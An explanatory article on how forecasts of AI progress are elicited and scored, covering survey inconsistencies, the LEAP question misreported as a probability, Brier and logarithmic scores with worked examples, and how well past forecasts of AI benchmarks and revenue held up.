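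The answers to the question about tasks contain a second inconsistency. Half of the researchers gave probabilities for set years, and the other half gave the years in which the probability would reach 10%, 50% and 90%. Among those who gave years, the median researcher expected a 50% chance within 20 years. Among those who gave probabilities, the median was 30% for 20 years and took 40 years to reach 50%. Earlier surveys showed the same pattern. Grace and colleagues don't know which format is more accurate, so they gave the two equal weight, and the 2047 estimate depends partly on that decision.

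### Which date should be the headline?

Adamczewski found that people report the survey's date for tasks far more often than its date for occupations. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026), a review of forecasting methods, gives the tasks date, 2047, as the survey's estimate and mentions full automation when discussing the limitations of surveys. A reader who sees only 2047 would not know that a similar question about occupations, put to the same population, produced 2116.

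The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz, in *AI Impacts Survey*, defends using the earlier date. He says the contrast between the two dates "makes no sense" and believes researchers were probably thinking more clearly about tasks. He would mostly ignore 2116 except when comparing the survey with others that use similar wording. He may well be right that the earlier date is more sensible, but an analyst who keeps the answer he finds more reasonable is partly reporting his own opinion, and a sceptic could use the same method to keep 2116.

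Adamczewski combines the two questions instead. He also takes the median of the researchers' probabilities, where Grace and colleagues took the mean, though he has very little confidence in that choice. The result is a 20% chance of full automation by 2048, 50% by 2073 and 80% by 2103. Combining the questions avoids cherry-picking, but the average of two incompatible answers isn't necessarily anyone's belief, and 2073 alone would also make a poor headline. He recommends giving at least two points on the curve, such as 2048 and 2103, and preferably the spread of opinion as well. The middle half of the researchers gave probabilities from 1% to 60% that full automation would be feasible by 2048. That range is much more informative than any single year, because it shows that a policymaker who consulted two of these researchers could easily hear completely different forecasts.

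AI Impacts has since published its 2024 survey, *Advanced AI according to 1,580 researchers: uncertain, unsafe, and sooner than we thought*. The answers would be more coherent if the dates for the two milestones had moved closer together. Earlier dates alone would not make them coherent, as the large shifts between 2022 and 2023 show.

### A share of votes reported as a probability

The problem with the AI Impacts surveys lies in the questions or the answers, whereas LEAP's problem arose later, when the Forecasting Research Institute described the panellists' answers.

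Murphy and colleagues released their report on the LEAP panel on 10 November 2025. Panellists had predicted what percentage of LEAP panellists would, at the end of 2030, choose each scenario for AI progress as the best match for what had happened. In the "rapid" scenario, AI outperforms any human software engineer and compresses years of research into days or weeks. *Introducing LEAP*, the institute's summary, reported the predictions as if they were probabilities of the scenarios, saying the average expert saw "a 23% chance" of rapid progress and a 28% chance of slow progress.

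The two are different quantities. Suppose a panellist thinks rapid progress has probability $p$. She expects a share $a$ of the panel to choose "rapid" if it happens and a share $b$ to choose it if it doesn't. The share she should expect overall is

$$pa + (1-p)b$$

LEAP scores this question by squared error, so the expected share is also her best answer. Three made-up panellists with very different views about AI could all give the answer 23%:

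| Panellist | Chance of rapid progress | Share choosing "rapid" if it happens | Share choosing "rapid" if it doesn't | Answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dora | 5% | 80% | 20% | 23% |
| Eli | 23% | 100% | 0% | 23% |
| Farah | 40% | 50% | 5% | 23% |

Only Eli's answer equals his probability of rapid progress, because he expects every panel member to judge correctly whether it has happened. Dora thinks rapid progress is very unlikely, but she expects a fifth of her colleagues to believe it has happened even if it hasn't.

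Yarrow Bouchard spotted the error and described it in *A major flaw in the Forecasting Research Institute’s “Longitudinal Expert AI Panel” survey* (2025). Bouchard also objected that "best matching" only means the closest of three options. Someone who expects less progress than the slow scenario describes still has to count that outcome as slow, and Bouchard thought even the slow scenario was extremely ambitious.

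The blogger titotal then raised the issue with the institute and found another mistake. A footnote in the report described the question as the probability that the panel would choose each scenario, which matched neither the question the panellists had answered nor the main text. The institute corrected the report, which now says the average expert thinks that 23% of LEAP panellists will say the state of AI most closely mirrors the rapid scenario.

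That fixed the description but not the data. Titotal argued that if the people who wrote the report had mixed up the three versions, many panellists had probably done so too. The question ran to three and a half pages, mostly describing the scenarios, and didn't remind panellists at the end what to estimate. At least one superforecaster admitted to misreading it. So the 23% probably averages some people's predictions about a vote with other people's probabilities of rapid progress, in unknown proportions.

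The institute had asked about a vote so that it could score the answers. Ezra Karger, the institute's research director, also argued that the question usefully separates a stubborn panellist's own opinion from what he expects his peers to conclude. But the question can't measure both by itself, as Dora and Farah show. Titotal proposed also asking for the panellist's own probability, even though nobody can score it. The institute also pointed out that the error had little effect on the report's main findings, which rested on several pieces of evidence, and titotal accepted this. The question was one of 18, though it was the closest to what most readers want to know.

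### Ways to check a number

Organisers can look for signs that an answer doesn't reflect a belief. The easiest way is to give randomly chosen groups different wordings of the same question. If the answers differ by more than chance would explain, the wording is affecting them, though this doesn't show which wording is better.

AI Impacts' *FAQ* explains that the 2023 survey asked about outcomes as bad as extinction in four different ways. Three wordings produced a median of 5% and one produced 10%, a reassuringly small difference next to a gap of 69 years or a factor of a million. The share of researchers who gave at least a 10% chance varied more, from 38% to 51%. But comparing wordings can't reveal a bias they all share. If people who answer in percentages tend to settle on 5% when they mean "unlikely but worrying", they may do so under all four wordings. Asking for odds instead of percentages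 would be a stronger test.

Logical checks test whether a person's answers are coherent. A panellist who gives AI extinction a higher probability than AI catastrophe has made a mistake, and the organisers can tell her without waiting until 2100. Conditional forecasts allow a similar check. If she says the chance of catastrophe is 2% with slow progress, 5% with moderate progress and 10% with rapid progress, her overall figure has to be between 2% and 10%.

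*AI Impacts Survey* applies this kind of reasoning to the 2023 results and finds that the researchers' forecasts of what AI will be like in 2043 are inconsistent with each other. But it is safer to run such checks on individuals' answers than on published medians. Suppose three panellists each give 80% to a different one of LEAP's three scenarios and 10% to each of the others. Each panellist's answers add up to 100%, but the median for every scenario is 10%, so the medians add up to only 30%.

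Written rationales are better at catching misunderstandings. If LEAP's panellists had each explained their 23%, a reader could have seen who was writing about AI and who was writing about the panel. A rationale can also show that someone has overlooked a condition or borrowed a figure from a well-known essay. Rationales take work, though. One XPT participant recalled spending about 90 minutes on a single forecast about pandemics and finding that other people's notes often seemed hastily written. People can also think of reasons after choosing a number, so a fluent rationale doesn't prove that the number came from it.

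Asking people the same question again can show how much of their answer is noise. If a panellist says 3% on Monday and 15% two weeks later, and nothing relevant has happened, neither figure deserves much weight. A commenter on *Existential risk from AI survey results* considers some fluctuation natural but a strong drift in one direction a sign of bias. That inference is reasonable over a few weeks, but over a year of rapid AI progress, a drift may just mean that people are learning.

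Comparing AI Impacts surveys from different years can't provide this check, because a shift in the median of a new sample doesn't show whether any individual's answer is stable. LEAP can provide it, because it questions the same panel over time. But the Forecasting Research Institute waited almost a year before first repeating a question, so the changes mix noise with responses to new information. Repeating a few questions within the same month, in odds for those who had first answered in percentages, would measure the noise and test whether experts are as sensitive to the format as the college graduates were.

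## How can the accuracy of an AI forecast be scored?

A forecaster can believe every number she publishes and still be wrong, so her accuracy can only be judged by comparing her forecasts with outcomes. A single outcome is very little evidence. If she gives an AI system a 70% chance of passing an exam and it fails, she may have misjudged the system, or her forecast may have been sound and the 30% chance of failure came up. Bröcker and Smith call it "difficult, if not impossible" to evaluate one probability forecast usefully, so researchers score a forecaster's whole record.

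### Three parts of the Brier score

In 1973 Allan Murphy showed that an average Brier score is the sum of three parts. MacKay (2025), in *Who has the best probabilities?*, explains the formula for a forecaster who uses only a few different probabilities, so that her questions fall into groups. Let $N$ be the number of questions and $f$ the share of all the events that happened. In group $k$ there are $N_k$ questions, she gave each the probability $q_k$, and a share $f_k$ happened. Then

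$$\text{Brier score} = \underbrace{\frac{1}{N}\sum_k N_k(q_k-f_k)^2}_{\text{calibration error}} - \underbrace{\frac{1}{N}\sum_k N_k(f_k-f)^2}_{\text{discrimination}} + \underbrace{f(1-f)}_{\text{uncertainty}}$$

Calibration error is the gap between the probabilities a forecaster gives and how often the events happen. Discrimination is the forecaster's ability to sort likely events from unlikely ones. Meteorologists call this "resolution", though *Decompositions of the mean continuous ranked probability score* (2023) also uses the clearer term "discrimination ability". Uncertainty depends only on the outcomes, so it is the same for everyone who answers the same questions.

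Suppose Gita answers 100 questions about AI, and 30 of the events happen.

| Gita's forecast | Questions | Happened | Calibration error | Discrimination |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 50 | 5 (10%) | 0 | 0.020 |
| 40% | 30 | 9 (30%) | 0.003 | 0 |
| 90% | 20 | 16 (80%) | 0.002 | 0.050 |
| All | 100 | 30 (30%) | 0.005 | 0.070 |

Uncertainty is $0.3 \times 0.7 = 0.21$, so her Brier score is $0.005 - 0.070 + 0.210 = 0.145$.

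Hugo, who answers 30% to everything, has no calibration error, but he also has no discrimination, and his Brier score is 0.21. *Pitfalls in Evaluating Language Model Forecasters* (Paleka, Goel and colleagues, 2025) gives another example, in which one of 100 cardinals is about to become pope. A forecaster who gives each cardinal 1% is perfectly calibrated. Another gives 10% to each of five front-runners, one of whom wins, and 0.5% to each of the rest. Her calibration is worse, since 20% of the cardinals she put at 10% became pope, but her forecast is more informative and has the better Brier score, at 0.0085 against 0.0099.

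Discrimination isn't enough either. A forecaster who gives 0% to everything that happens and 100% to everything that doesn't has the highest possible discrimination, as *Discrimination, Calibration, and Ranking* (2026) points out, because the formula ignores which group got the higher forecasts. His calibration error is 1, and so is his Brier score, the worst possible. *Benchmarking Forecasting Agents on Yesterday's Tomorrows* (2026) warns of a less extreme case, in which a forecaster who separates events well can get a good score despite being overconfident. The events Gita gives 90% happen only 80% of the time, so a reader who needs the probability itself has to check her calibration separately.

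### The logarithmic score

The Brier score for a single question cannot exceed 1, so if an event happens, a forecaster who called it very unlikely scores almost the same as one who called it impossible. The logarithmic score, also called the Ignorance score, has no upper limit. The table compares the two scores for an event that happens, using natural logarithms.

| Probability given to the event | Brier score | Logarithmic score |
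|---|---|---|
| 50% | 0.25 | 0.69 |
| 10% | 0.81 | 2.30 |
| 3% | 0.94 | 3.51 |
| 0.38% | 0.99 | 5.57 |
| 0% | 1 | Infinite |

*Algorithmic Bayesian Epistemology* (2024) therefore recommends the logarithmic score to people who care about the difference between very low and extremely low probabilities. MacKay's formulas imply that, under the logarithmic score, the expected penalty for being one percentage point off is nearly nine times as large when the true probability is 3% as when it is 50%. Under the Brier score, the expected penalty is the same in both cases.

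*The problem with the Brier score* argues that the Brier score can rate a forecast of zero above a reasonable attempt at a very small probability. Serafini, Naylor and colleagues (2021) show in *Ranking earthquake forecasts using proper scoring rules* that, on average, zero scores better than any forecast more than twice the true probability. For example, if the true probability is 3%, a forecast of 0% scores better on average than a forecast of 7%.

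That result is strange if we measure error by ratios, but not if we measure it in percentage points, since 0% is three points off and 7% is four. Serafini and colleagues think the choice of score should depend on the task. They suggest the logarithmic score where overconfidence may lead to deaths, as in an earthquake alarm, and by that standard forecasts of AI catastrophe need it too.

The weakness of the logarithmic score is that one answer can dominate a forecaster's record. If she gives 0.01% to something that happens, she adds 9.2 to her total penalty, more than she would add by answering 50% to a dozen other questions. If the organisers marked that question wrongly, their mistake ruins her record. Paleka and colleagues recommend reporting the Brier score, the logarithmic score and calibration together, which is sensible because each misses something.

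### A score needs a baseline

Gita's 0.145 means nothing until someone says how hard her questions were. The uncertainty term gives one standard of comparison, because it equals the Brier score of a person who always answers with the overall frequency, as Hugo did. *Variance estimation for Brier Score decomposition* (2013) counts a forecast as useful only if it beats that benchmark, which requires more discrimination than calibration error. The usual way to express the comparison is a skill score:

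$$\text{skill} = 1 - \frac{\text{forecaster's Brier score}}{\text{baseline's Brier score}}$$

Gita's skill is $1 - 0.145/0.21$, or 31%. If only five of the 100 events had happened, always answering 5% would have scored 0.0475, and a score of 0.145 would have been about three times as bad as the baseline.

Hugo's baseline is a little unfair, since nobody knows the overall frequency in advance. For AI progress, researchers more often use simple rules that anyone could have applied on the day of the forecast. The "no change" rule predicts that next year's figure will equal this year's, and trend extrapolation predicts that it will keep changing at the same rate. If the best model scored 40% on a test two years ago and 55% last year, the first rule predicts 55% this year and the second predicts 70%. A forecaster who says 65% when the answer is 72% easily beats the first rule but loses to the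 second, so whether she has any skill depends on the choice of rule.

Simple rules can be hard to beat. They outperformed the typical individual in the XPT. The Forecasting Research Institute attributes this to the many questions about unlikely events that didn't happen or quantities that change slowly.

### Finley's tornadoes

The best-known warning about scores without baselines is from 1884. Between March and May of that year J. P. Finley, a sergeant in the US Army Signal Corps, forecast whether conditions in each of 18 districts favoured tornadoes. Murphy (1996), in *The Finley Affair*, pools the results:

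| | Tornado | No tornado | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Finley forecast a tornado | 28 | 72 | 100 |
| Finley forecast no tornado | 23 | 2,680 | 2,703 |
| Total | 51 | 2,752 | 2,803 |

Finley's tornado forecasts were right 2,708 times out of 2,803, or 96.6% of the time. Two months after he published his results, G. K. Gilbert pointed out in the same journal that someone who never forecast a tornado would have been right 98.2% of the time.

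Finley's forecasts were still much better than saying "no tornado" every day. He caught 28 of the 51 tornadoes, and by luck alone he would have caught about two. Gilbert proposed a measure that removes the lucky hits, and Finley scored 0.216 out of 1 on it. The philosopher C. S. Peirce took the share of tornadoes Finley caught (28 of 51) and subtracted the share of occasions without a tornado on which he gave a false alarm (72 of 2,752), which gave 0.523. Never forecasting a tornado scores zero on both measures.

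The two measures differ so much because Finley's 72 false alarms are a large share of his 100 warnings but a tiny share of the 2,752 occasions without a tornado. M. H. Doolittle, a mathematician who joined the argument, proposed another measure but doubted that any single number could sum up forecasts with three or more possible outcomes.

Counting correct answers fails for AI catastrophe in the same way. If any forecast under 50% counts as a "no", then the XPT's superforecasters, its experts and someone who has never thought about AI all get a perfect score for every year in which humanity survives.

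### How many rare events does it take?

Scoring the probabilities themselves avoids Finley's problem, but it still takes many questions to tell a good forecaster from a lucky one. MacKay imagines a forecaster who always says 60% when the true probability is 50%. Over 100 questions, she has a 16% chance of scoring better than someone who knows the true probabilities. Over 400 questions, the chance falls to 2%. By the same calculation, it would be 27% over the XPT's 38 resolved questions.

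Rare events make this much worse. Suppose there are many independent questions, each about an event with a true probability of 3%. Iris always gives the correct probability, 3%, which was also the median expert's forecast for extinction in the XPT. Jonas always answers 0.38%, like the median superforecaster. Serafini and colleagues show how to calculate the average and spread of the difference between two forecasters' scores, which can be used to work out how long Iris needs to prove that she is right.

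When an event happens, Jonas's Brier score is worse than hers by

$$(1-0.0038)^2 - (1-0.03)^2 = 0.0515$$

When it doesn't, his score is better by

$$0.03^2 - 0.0038^2 = 0.00089$$

On average, Iris's lead per question is

$$0.03 \times 0.0515 - 0.97 \times 0.00089 = 0.00069$$

The lead varies a lot from one question to the next, with a standard deviation of

$$\sqrt{0.03 \times 0.97} \times (0.0515 + 0.00089) = 0.0089$$

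Over $N$ questions, the standard error of her average lead is $0.0089/\sqrt{N}$. Her expected lead reaches two standard errors, a common threshold for ruling out luck, when

$$N = \left(\frac{2 \times 0.0089}{0.00069}\right)^2 \approx 680$$

with the unrounded figures. By then about 20 of the events should have happened, against the two or three that Jonas's forecasts imply.

A likelihood ratio can give an answer sooner. It is the probability of the observed outcomes according to Iris, divided by their probability according to Jonas, and its logarithm is the difference between their total logarithmic scores. Each event that happens multiplies the ratio by $0.03/0.0038 = 7.9$ in her favour. Each one that doesn't happen multiplies it by $0.9962/0.97 = 1.027$ in his. The expected gain in the logarithm is therefore

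$$0.03\ln 7.9 - 0.97\ln 1.027 = 0.036$$

per question. The logarithm of 20 is 3.0, so after about 83 questions Iris can expect odds of 20 to 1 in her favour, measured on the logarithmic scale.

The figure of 83 is based on the expected result, so 83 questions may not be enough. The ratio passes 20 only if at least three of the 83 events happen, which has a 46% chance. There is an 8% chance that none happens, in which case the evidence favours Jonas by about nine to one although he is wrong. Most of the reduction in questions comes from using a less strict test. If Iris has to lead by two standard errors on the logarithmic score, she needs about 390 questions.

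Seismologists can at least collect that many. Serafini and colleagues consider two forecasts for 10,000 small areas, one giving each area a 0.1% chance of an earthquake and the other a third of that. Their test picks the higher forecast if more than 12 areas have an earthquake and the lower one if fewer than two do. If the higher forecast is exactly right, ten areas will have an earthquake on average, so the test will usually pick neither.

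Forecasts of human extinction by 2100 can be scored on only one question. If humanity survives, the likelihood ratio will favour the superforecasters over the experts by 1.027 to 1, which is almost no evidence.

Researchers can compare a forecast directly with an estimate of the true probability only where they can replay the same situation many times. In *ForecastBench-Sim*, Lee, Merrill and colleagues (2026) paused simulated cities from an old computer game and played each one forward 1,000 times with different random events. They used the share of replays in which something happened as an estimate of its true probability. They asked each of 24 AI models 940 questions about rare events. On average, the events happened in 1.5% of replays, while the models' average forecasts ranged from 5% to 30%.

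Some overestimation was inevitable because Lee and colleagues chose these questions for their low true probabilities. Even a well-calibrated forecaster who can't tell which events are rare will assign those events too high a probability. More capable models overestimated less. Nobody has a simulator of the coming century good enough to score forecasts of AI catastrophe this way.

### A better record until the event comes

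The forecaster Nuño Sempere describes a related problem in *Hurdles of using forecasting as a tool for making sense of AI*. Suppose a terrible pandemic has a 2% chance of happening each year, so the average wait is about 50 years. One forecaster says 2% every year and another says practically zero. Sempere argues that the forecaster who correctly said 2% will have the poorer record when the pandemic arrives.

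In every quiet year, the 2% forecaster adds 0.0004 to her total Brier score and her rival, who forecasts zero, adds nothing, so he can stay ahead for decades. The year of the pandemic usually reverses this. He adds 1 and she adds 0.96, and the difference of 0.04 makes up for 99 quiet years. She finishes ahead unless more than 99 quiet years come first, which has a 14% chance if the true annual risk is 2%. Under the logarithmic score, he can never recover, because a forecast of exactly zero receives an infinite penalty when the event happens.

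The scores are therefore corrected in most cases, but only after the disaster that the forecasts were about. Sempere also suspects that forecasters have adapted to a period of slow technological change, in which expecting little to happen was a good habit. If AI ends that period, a long record from it would be weak evidence of how well they will forecast afterwards.

### Which questions make up the record?

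An AI system's forecasting score depends partly on which questions are chosen. Paleka and colleagues found that about half of the 6,402 questions in one sample from ForecastBench, which tests AI systems as forecasters, came from a single database of armed conflicts. A system could score well on that sample without knowing much about other subjects.

The mix of likely and unlikely events also affects the average Brier score. In another of their examples, half the questions are coin tosses and half are about events with a 5% chance. A forecaster who foresees every rare event but knows nothing about the coin tosses averages 0.125. That is worse than the average of about 0.10 for a forecaster who knows nothing about the rare events but cuts her score on the coin tosses from 0.25 to 0.15. An average over mixed questions about AI will likewise be a poor measure of who is good at spotting rare dangers.

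Forecasters who answer different questions are even harder to compare. *Agentic Forecasting with Structured Linguistic Beliefs* (2026) describes two remedies. One subtracts an estimate of each question's difficulty from the Brier score. The other is the peer score used by the forecasting site Metaculus, which compares the logarithm of a forecaster's probability with the average logarithm of the other forecasters' probabilities. A peer score depends on who else took part, so a high score may reflect weak competitors rather than skill.

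Questions about AI progress also tend to have related answers. *Automating Forecasting Question Generation and Resolution for AI Evaluation* (2026) advises question writers to keep outcomes as uncorrelated as possible, so that nobody benefits too much from one lucky guess. This is hard with AI benchmarks, because a better language model usually improves on several at once. Lee and colleagues rank their 24 models on the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many public benchmarks into one scale. If the errors on four benchmark questions have a pairwise correlation of 0.8, their average is about as reliable as that of 1.2 independent questions.

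Related questions also make it easier to win a prize by gambling. Suppose ten benchmark questions will all resolve yes if AI progress speeds up and no if it doesn't, and the chance of a speedup is 50%. An honest forecaster says 50% to all ten and scores 0.25. A gambler who says 100% to all ten scores either a perfect 0 or the worst possible 1. He does worse on average but comes first half the time, so the winner of a tournament about AI may just be the person who bet most heavily on the outcome that happened.

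### Terms, dates and groups

When a forecast uses vague terms, its score can depend on who scores it. H. H. Clayton, a weather forecaster at the Blue Hill Observatory in Massachusetts, complained in 1891 that the verification methods of his day did not account for how vague or definite a prediction was. He had already argued for stating in advance how much latitude a forecast gets, to keep personal judgment out of the scoring. AI forecasters have the same problem. Sempere's colleague Misha Yagudin knows of at least five definitions of "human-level AGI". The XPT dealt with this by asking whether the philosopher Nick Bostrom will affirm by 2030 that AGI exists. That question will get a clear answer, but forecasters are partly predicting what Bostrom will say.

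Errors in resolving questions distort scores most for forecasts near zero. Paleka and colleagues cite an error rate of 1–5% for one set of questions that a program generated and resolved. If 1% of true "yes" answers are recorded as "no", and 1% of true "no" answers as "yes", a forecaster who correctly believes 0.38% will get her best expected score by publishing 1.4%.

Organisers can also ask for a level, such as a test score at the end of 2025, or a date, such as the year in which AI wins gold at the International Mathematical Olympiad. The XPT did both. The same mistake can look much larger in one form than in the other. If the best score on a test jumps from 50% to 80% in a year, someone who expected no improvement is 30 points off on the level but only a year late on the date. Near the top of the scale, where scores may rise by only two points in a year, a forecaster can be a year late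 on the date and still look very accurate on the level.

Forecasts of quantities usually come with a range, and scorers can check whether that range is well calibrated. Outcomes should exceed a forecaster's 75th percentile about a quarter of the time. In a simulated strategy game, Lee and colleagues found that outcomes exceeded the models' 75th percentile 56% of the time when the models forecast 150 turns ahead, so those estimates were much too low.

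Scoring forecasts of dates can introduce selection bias. A forecast that something will happen in 2040 can be proved wrong by 2026 only if the event has already happened. A list of milestones that AI has reached will therefore include every forecast that proved too late and leave out late forecasts that may still prove right, which makes forecasters as a group look too cautious. Paleka and colleagues found the same fault in a set of past questions that had all resolved by January 2024. One asked whether Sudan would have a civil war before 2036, which could have resolved that early only if the answer was yes. Organisers can avoid this bias by asking for the probability that something will happen by a fixed date and scoring every answer on that date.

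Finally, a group's combined forecast isn't comparable with an individual's. Suppose one person says 20% and another says 60%. If the event happens, their average forecast of 40% gets a Brier score of 0.36, while their own scores average 0.40. If it doesn't happen, the figures are 0.16 and 0.20. MacKay explains that under scores such as the Brier, the average forecast always does at least as well as the forecasters do on average.

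Taking the median of a group's forecasts usually improves the score too, but not always. If two people say 0%, a third says 90% and the event happens, the median gets a Brier score of 1, which is worse than the individuals' average of 0.67. Someone comparing experts with superforecasters should therefore compare the medians of similarly sized groups, or compare individuals with individuals. Otherwise, the effect of pooling forecasts may be mistaken for a difference in skill.

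## How accurate have forecasts of AI progress been?

Since 2022, most forecasters have expected AI to improve more slowly than it did. Superforecasters and the public have usually underestimated progress the most, and AI experts a little less, while company leaders have tended to overestimate it. But some forecasts of AI test scores for 2025 were nearly perfect, and most forecasters were right that AI would have little effect on GDP or employment by now.

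### The same survey in 2016 and 2022

In 2016 AI Impacts asked 352 researchers when AI would reach each of 32 milestones, such as writing a high-school history essay. The blogger Scott Alexander checked their median dates in 2023, in *Through a Glass Darkly*. By his count, the researchers' dates were too early for six milestones and too late for six, and they had the exact year for the history essay. The outcome fell outside their 90% range for only one milestone. They had been 90% sure that AI would have beaten the best human players of the video game Angry Birds by then, and it hadn't.

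In the summer of 2022, AI Impacts asked a mostly new group of researchers the same questions, and their forecasts were far less accurate. When Alexander checked, AI had reached nine of the milestones, all before the researchers' median dates. For eight of the nine, the researchers had put the chance of AI succeeding so soon below 10%. AI had already reached three of the nine when the survey went out. The program Pluribus had beaten a World Series of Poker champion in 2019, but the median researcher expected AI to be good enough to win the World Series in 2027.

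The 2022 researchers were also bad at predicting which tasks AI would manage first. The order they expected had a correlation of only 0.1 to 0.2 with the actual order. In Brier score terms, their forecasts had little discrimination as well as poor calibration.

Alexander suspects that researchers pick a number of years that sounds reasonable, whenever they are asked. In both surveys they put moderately hard tasks about five to ten years away. Their predicted dates moved later by a median of three years between the surveys. The dates would not have moved if researchers had kept their 2016 expectations, and would have moved six years later if they had repeated the same number of years. If Alexander is right, the 2016 group was partly lucky, because their stock answer happened to be about right for the moderately hard tasks.

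### The XPT's resolved questions

The XPT took place in the same summer as the second survey. The table shows the probabilities XPT participants gave to the results that AI later achieved, as reported in the Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong*. MATH contains competition problems, MMLU contains exam questions in many subjects, and QuALITY contains questions about long passages of text.

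| Result | Superforecasters | Experts |
|---|---|---|
| Score reached on MATH | 9.3% | 21.4% |
| Score reached on MMLU | 7.2% | 25% |
| Score reached on QuALITY | 20.1% | 43.5% |
| Gold-level result at the International Mathematical Olympiad by July 2025 | 2.3% | 8.6% |
| Average | 9.7% | 24.6% |

The experts gave all four results higher probabilities than the superforecasters did, but still put each below 50%. Over all 38 resolved questions, however, the two groups were about equally accurate. The most and least accurate groups of participants differed by only 0.18 standard deviations, which could easily be due to luck.

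Both groups, by contrast, overestimated progress in climate technology. The median superforecaster expected hydrogen made with renewable electricity to cost $4.50 a kilogram in 2024, and the median expert expected $3.50, but it cost $7.50. The median superforecaster expected machines to capture 0.32 million tonnes of carbon dioxide from the air that year, and the median expert expected 0.60 million, but the real figure was 0.01 million.

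So the participants weren't reluctant to predict technological change in general. The climate results also cast some doubt on whether the experts did better on AI because they knew more. In both fields the specialists expected faster progress than the superforecasters did, which made their forecasts more accurate on AI but less accurate on hydrogen and carbon capture. The AI experts may have known more, or they may just have had the usual optimism of specialists in a field where optimism turned out to be right.

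Taking the median of the participants' forecasts improved accuracy by about one standard deviation. There is weak evidence that these medians beat a forecast of no change, which individual participants did not. The medians did not beat an extrapolation of the current trend. Expertise and practice still helped, as a comparison sample of educated members of the public scored 1.82 standard deviations below the median participant, which would put them at about the third percentile.

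### A group that got 2025 nearly right

A survey by the website AI Digest is the best counterexample to the claim that everyone underestimates AI progress. Around the end of 2024, 421 people forecast where AI would be a year later. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress?* compares their median forecasts with what happened.

| Measure | At the time of the survey | Median forecast for end of 2025 | Result |
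|---|---|---|---|
| RE-Bench (machine-learning research; human experts = 1) | 0.60 | 1.1 | 1.13 |
| SWE-Bench Verified (real software problems) | 55%, then 72% | 88% | 81% |
| Cybench (cybersecurity contests) | 35% | 62% | 82% |
| OSWorld (using a computer) | 24.5% | 60% | 72.6% |
| FrontierMath (very hard mathematics) | 2%, then 24% | 40% | 40.7% |
| Yearly revenue of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI | $4.7 billion | $16 billion | $30.4 billion |
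| Americans naming technology as the country's top problem | About 0.4% | 2% | About 0.6% |

Two of the starting scores have a second figure because OpenAI announced a much stronger model, o3, while the survey was open. Some respondents therefore saw out-of-date scores when they answered, which makes the 40% for FrontierMath more impressive.

These forecasters were an unusual group. Most joined through AI Digest's newsletter and its posts on X, and half expected machines to do every task better and more cheaply than people by 2030. Their success could mean that people who follow AI closely forecast it well, or that people who expect fast progress do well in a year when progress is fast. The first explanation has slightly more support, because respondents who expected such machines before 2030 were no more accurate than those who expected them later.

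Even this group underestimated revenue by almost half. The survey gave them an outdated starting figure, since the companies' revenue at the end of 2024 was nearer $6.4 billion. But many respondents were extrapolating growth of two to three times a year, and revenue grew 4.8-fold. Starting from $6.4 billion, even threefold growth would have reached only $19.2 billion.

Respondents to the survey also forecast OpenAI's ratings of how dangerous its own models were. The median respondent gave a 60% chance that the company would raise its rating for cybersecurity, 65% for a model's ability to act autonomously, and 30% for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. Many respondents doubted that AI could give a novice meaningful help with such weapons. OpenAI raised all three ratings. The average Brier score of the median forecasts is 0.258, slightly worse than answering 50% each time.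 Three questions are far too few to judge the respondents' accuracy, and they concern a company's assessments rather than actual harm, but they are among the few scored forecasts about the dangers of AI.

### LEAP's first year and a half

The experts and superforecasters on the LEAP panel have mostly underestimated AI progress since they began forecasting in 2025. AI has already passed or nearly reached some of the levels they forecast for future dates.

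| Question | Typical forecast | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| Best score on LiveCodeBench Pro (Hard), 2026 | Experts 14% | 33% soon after the survey closed in December 2025 |
| Longest 80% time horizon by end of 2026 | Experts 3.4 hours, superforecasters 3.5, public 3 | 3.1 hours by 8 May 2026 |
| Share of work assisted by AI, end of 2025 | 4% | 5.7% |
| Yearly revenue of OpenAI and Anthropic, end of 2026 | Superforecasters $90 billion | $100 billion by July 2026 |

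LiveCodeBench Pro is a set of difficult programming problems. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research* reports that the median expert expected a score of 33% at the end of 2030. OpenAI's GPT-5.2 reached that score about five years early. However, a reader commented on the post that the hard set had only 15 problems, of which GPT-5.2 solved five. The four best earlier models had solved one each and three different problems between them, so GPT-5.2 added two to the number AI could already solve. Todd gives a higher score for the end of 2025, 53%. By either figure, the forecast of 14% was much too low.

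An AI model's time horizon is the length of task it can complete at a given success rate, measured by how long the task takes a skilled person. The research group METR publishes horizons for 50% and 80% success. The 50% horizon is longer, so a forecast of one can't be scored against a measurement of the other. LEAP asked about the 80% horizon. The record was 1.5 hours when the survey opened on 20 April 2026, and the median forecasts allowed for it to roughly double by December. Before the survey closed, METR published a result of 3.1 hours for a preview of Anthropic's Mythos model, so the record had already doubled. The Forecasting Research Institute reports that the same panellists had also estimated when the 80% horizon would reach eight hours. The median answer was 2028 among superforecasters, 2030 among experts and 2037 among the public. Going from 3.1 hours to eight takes fewer than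 one and a half further doublings.

The forecasting error for AI-assisted work is smaller than it looks in percentage terms, but the typical forecast for the end of 2025 amounted to no change from the starting figure. That figure was 4.1%, according to AIgazine's *LEAP Experts Forecast 18% of Work Hours AI-Assisted by 2030*.

Todd, who assembled several of these comparisons in October 2026, was more optimistic than most of the panel, but he expected the best FrontierMath score to be only 32% at the end of 2026, and 97% in 2030. The actual best score was 40% at the end of 2025 and 94% by September 2026. AI Digest's respondents, answering several months before him, had expected 40% at the end of 2025. The forecasts evidently depended heavily on who was on the panel, even for a single well-defined test.

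Todd judged that three of his LEAP forecasts were within the ranges he gave and two were much too slow. His forecast of a six-hour 80% time horizon by the end of 2026 seemed on track in October. His median forecast for the leading companies' revenue, $225 billion a year by the end of 2026, may prove too high.

He gives two reasons for his mistakes. Progress had sped up in 2024, and in early 2025 he couldn't tell whether the faster trend would last, so he often forecast something halfway between the old trend and the new one. He also read benchmark scores on the wrong scale. When scores are low, the same amount of progress that raises a score from 2% to 4% would raise a score of 10% to 20%, not to 12%. Anyone who thinks in percentage points will keep underestimating progress until the score nears its ceiling.

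Todd's comparison covers only some of the panel's questions, and he chose them after seeing many of the results. A formal ranking of all the panellists would be better evidence. The Forecasting Research Institute has said it looks forward to identifying the most accurate panellists and seeing what they believe about other subjects.

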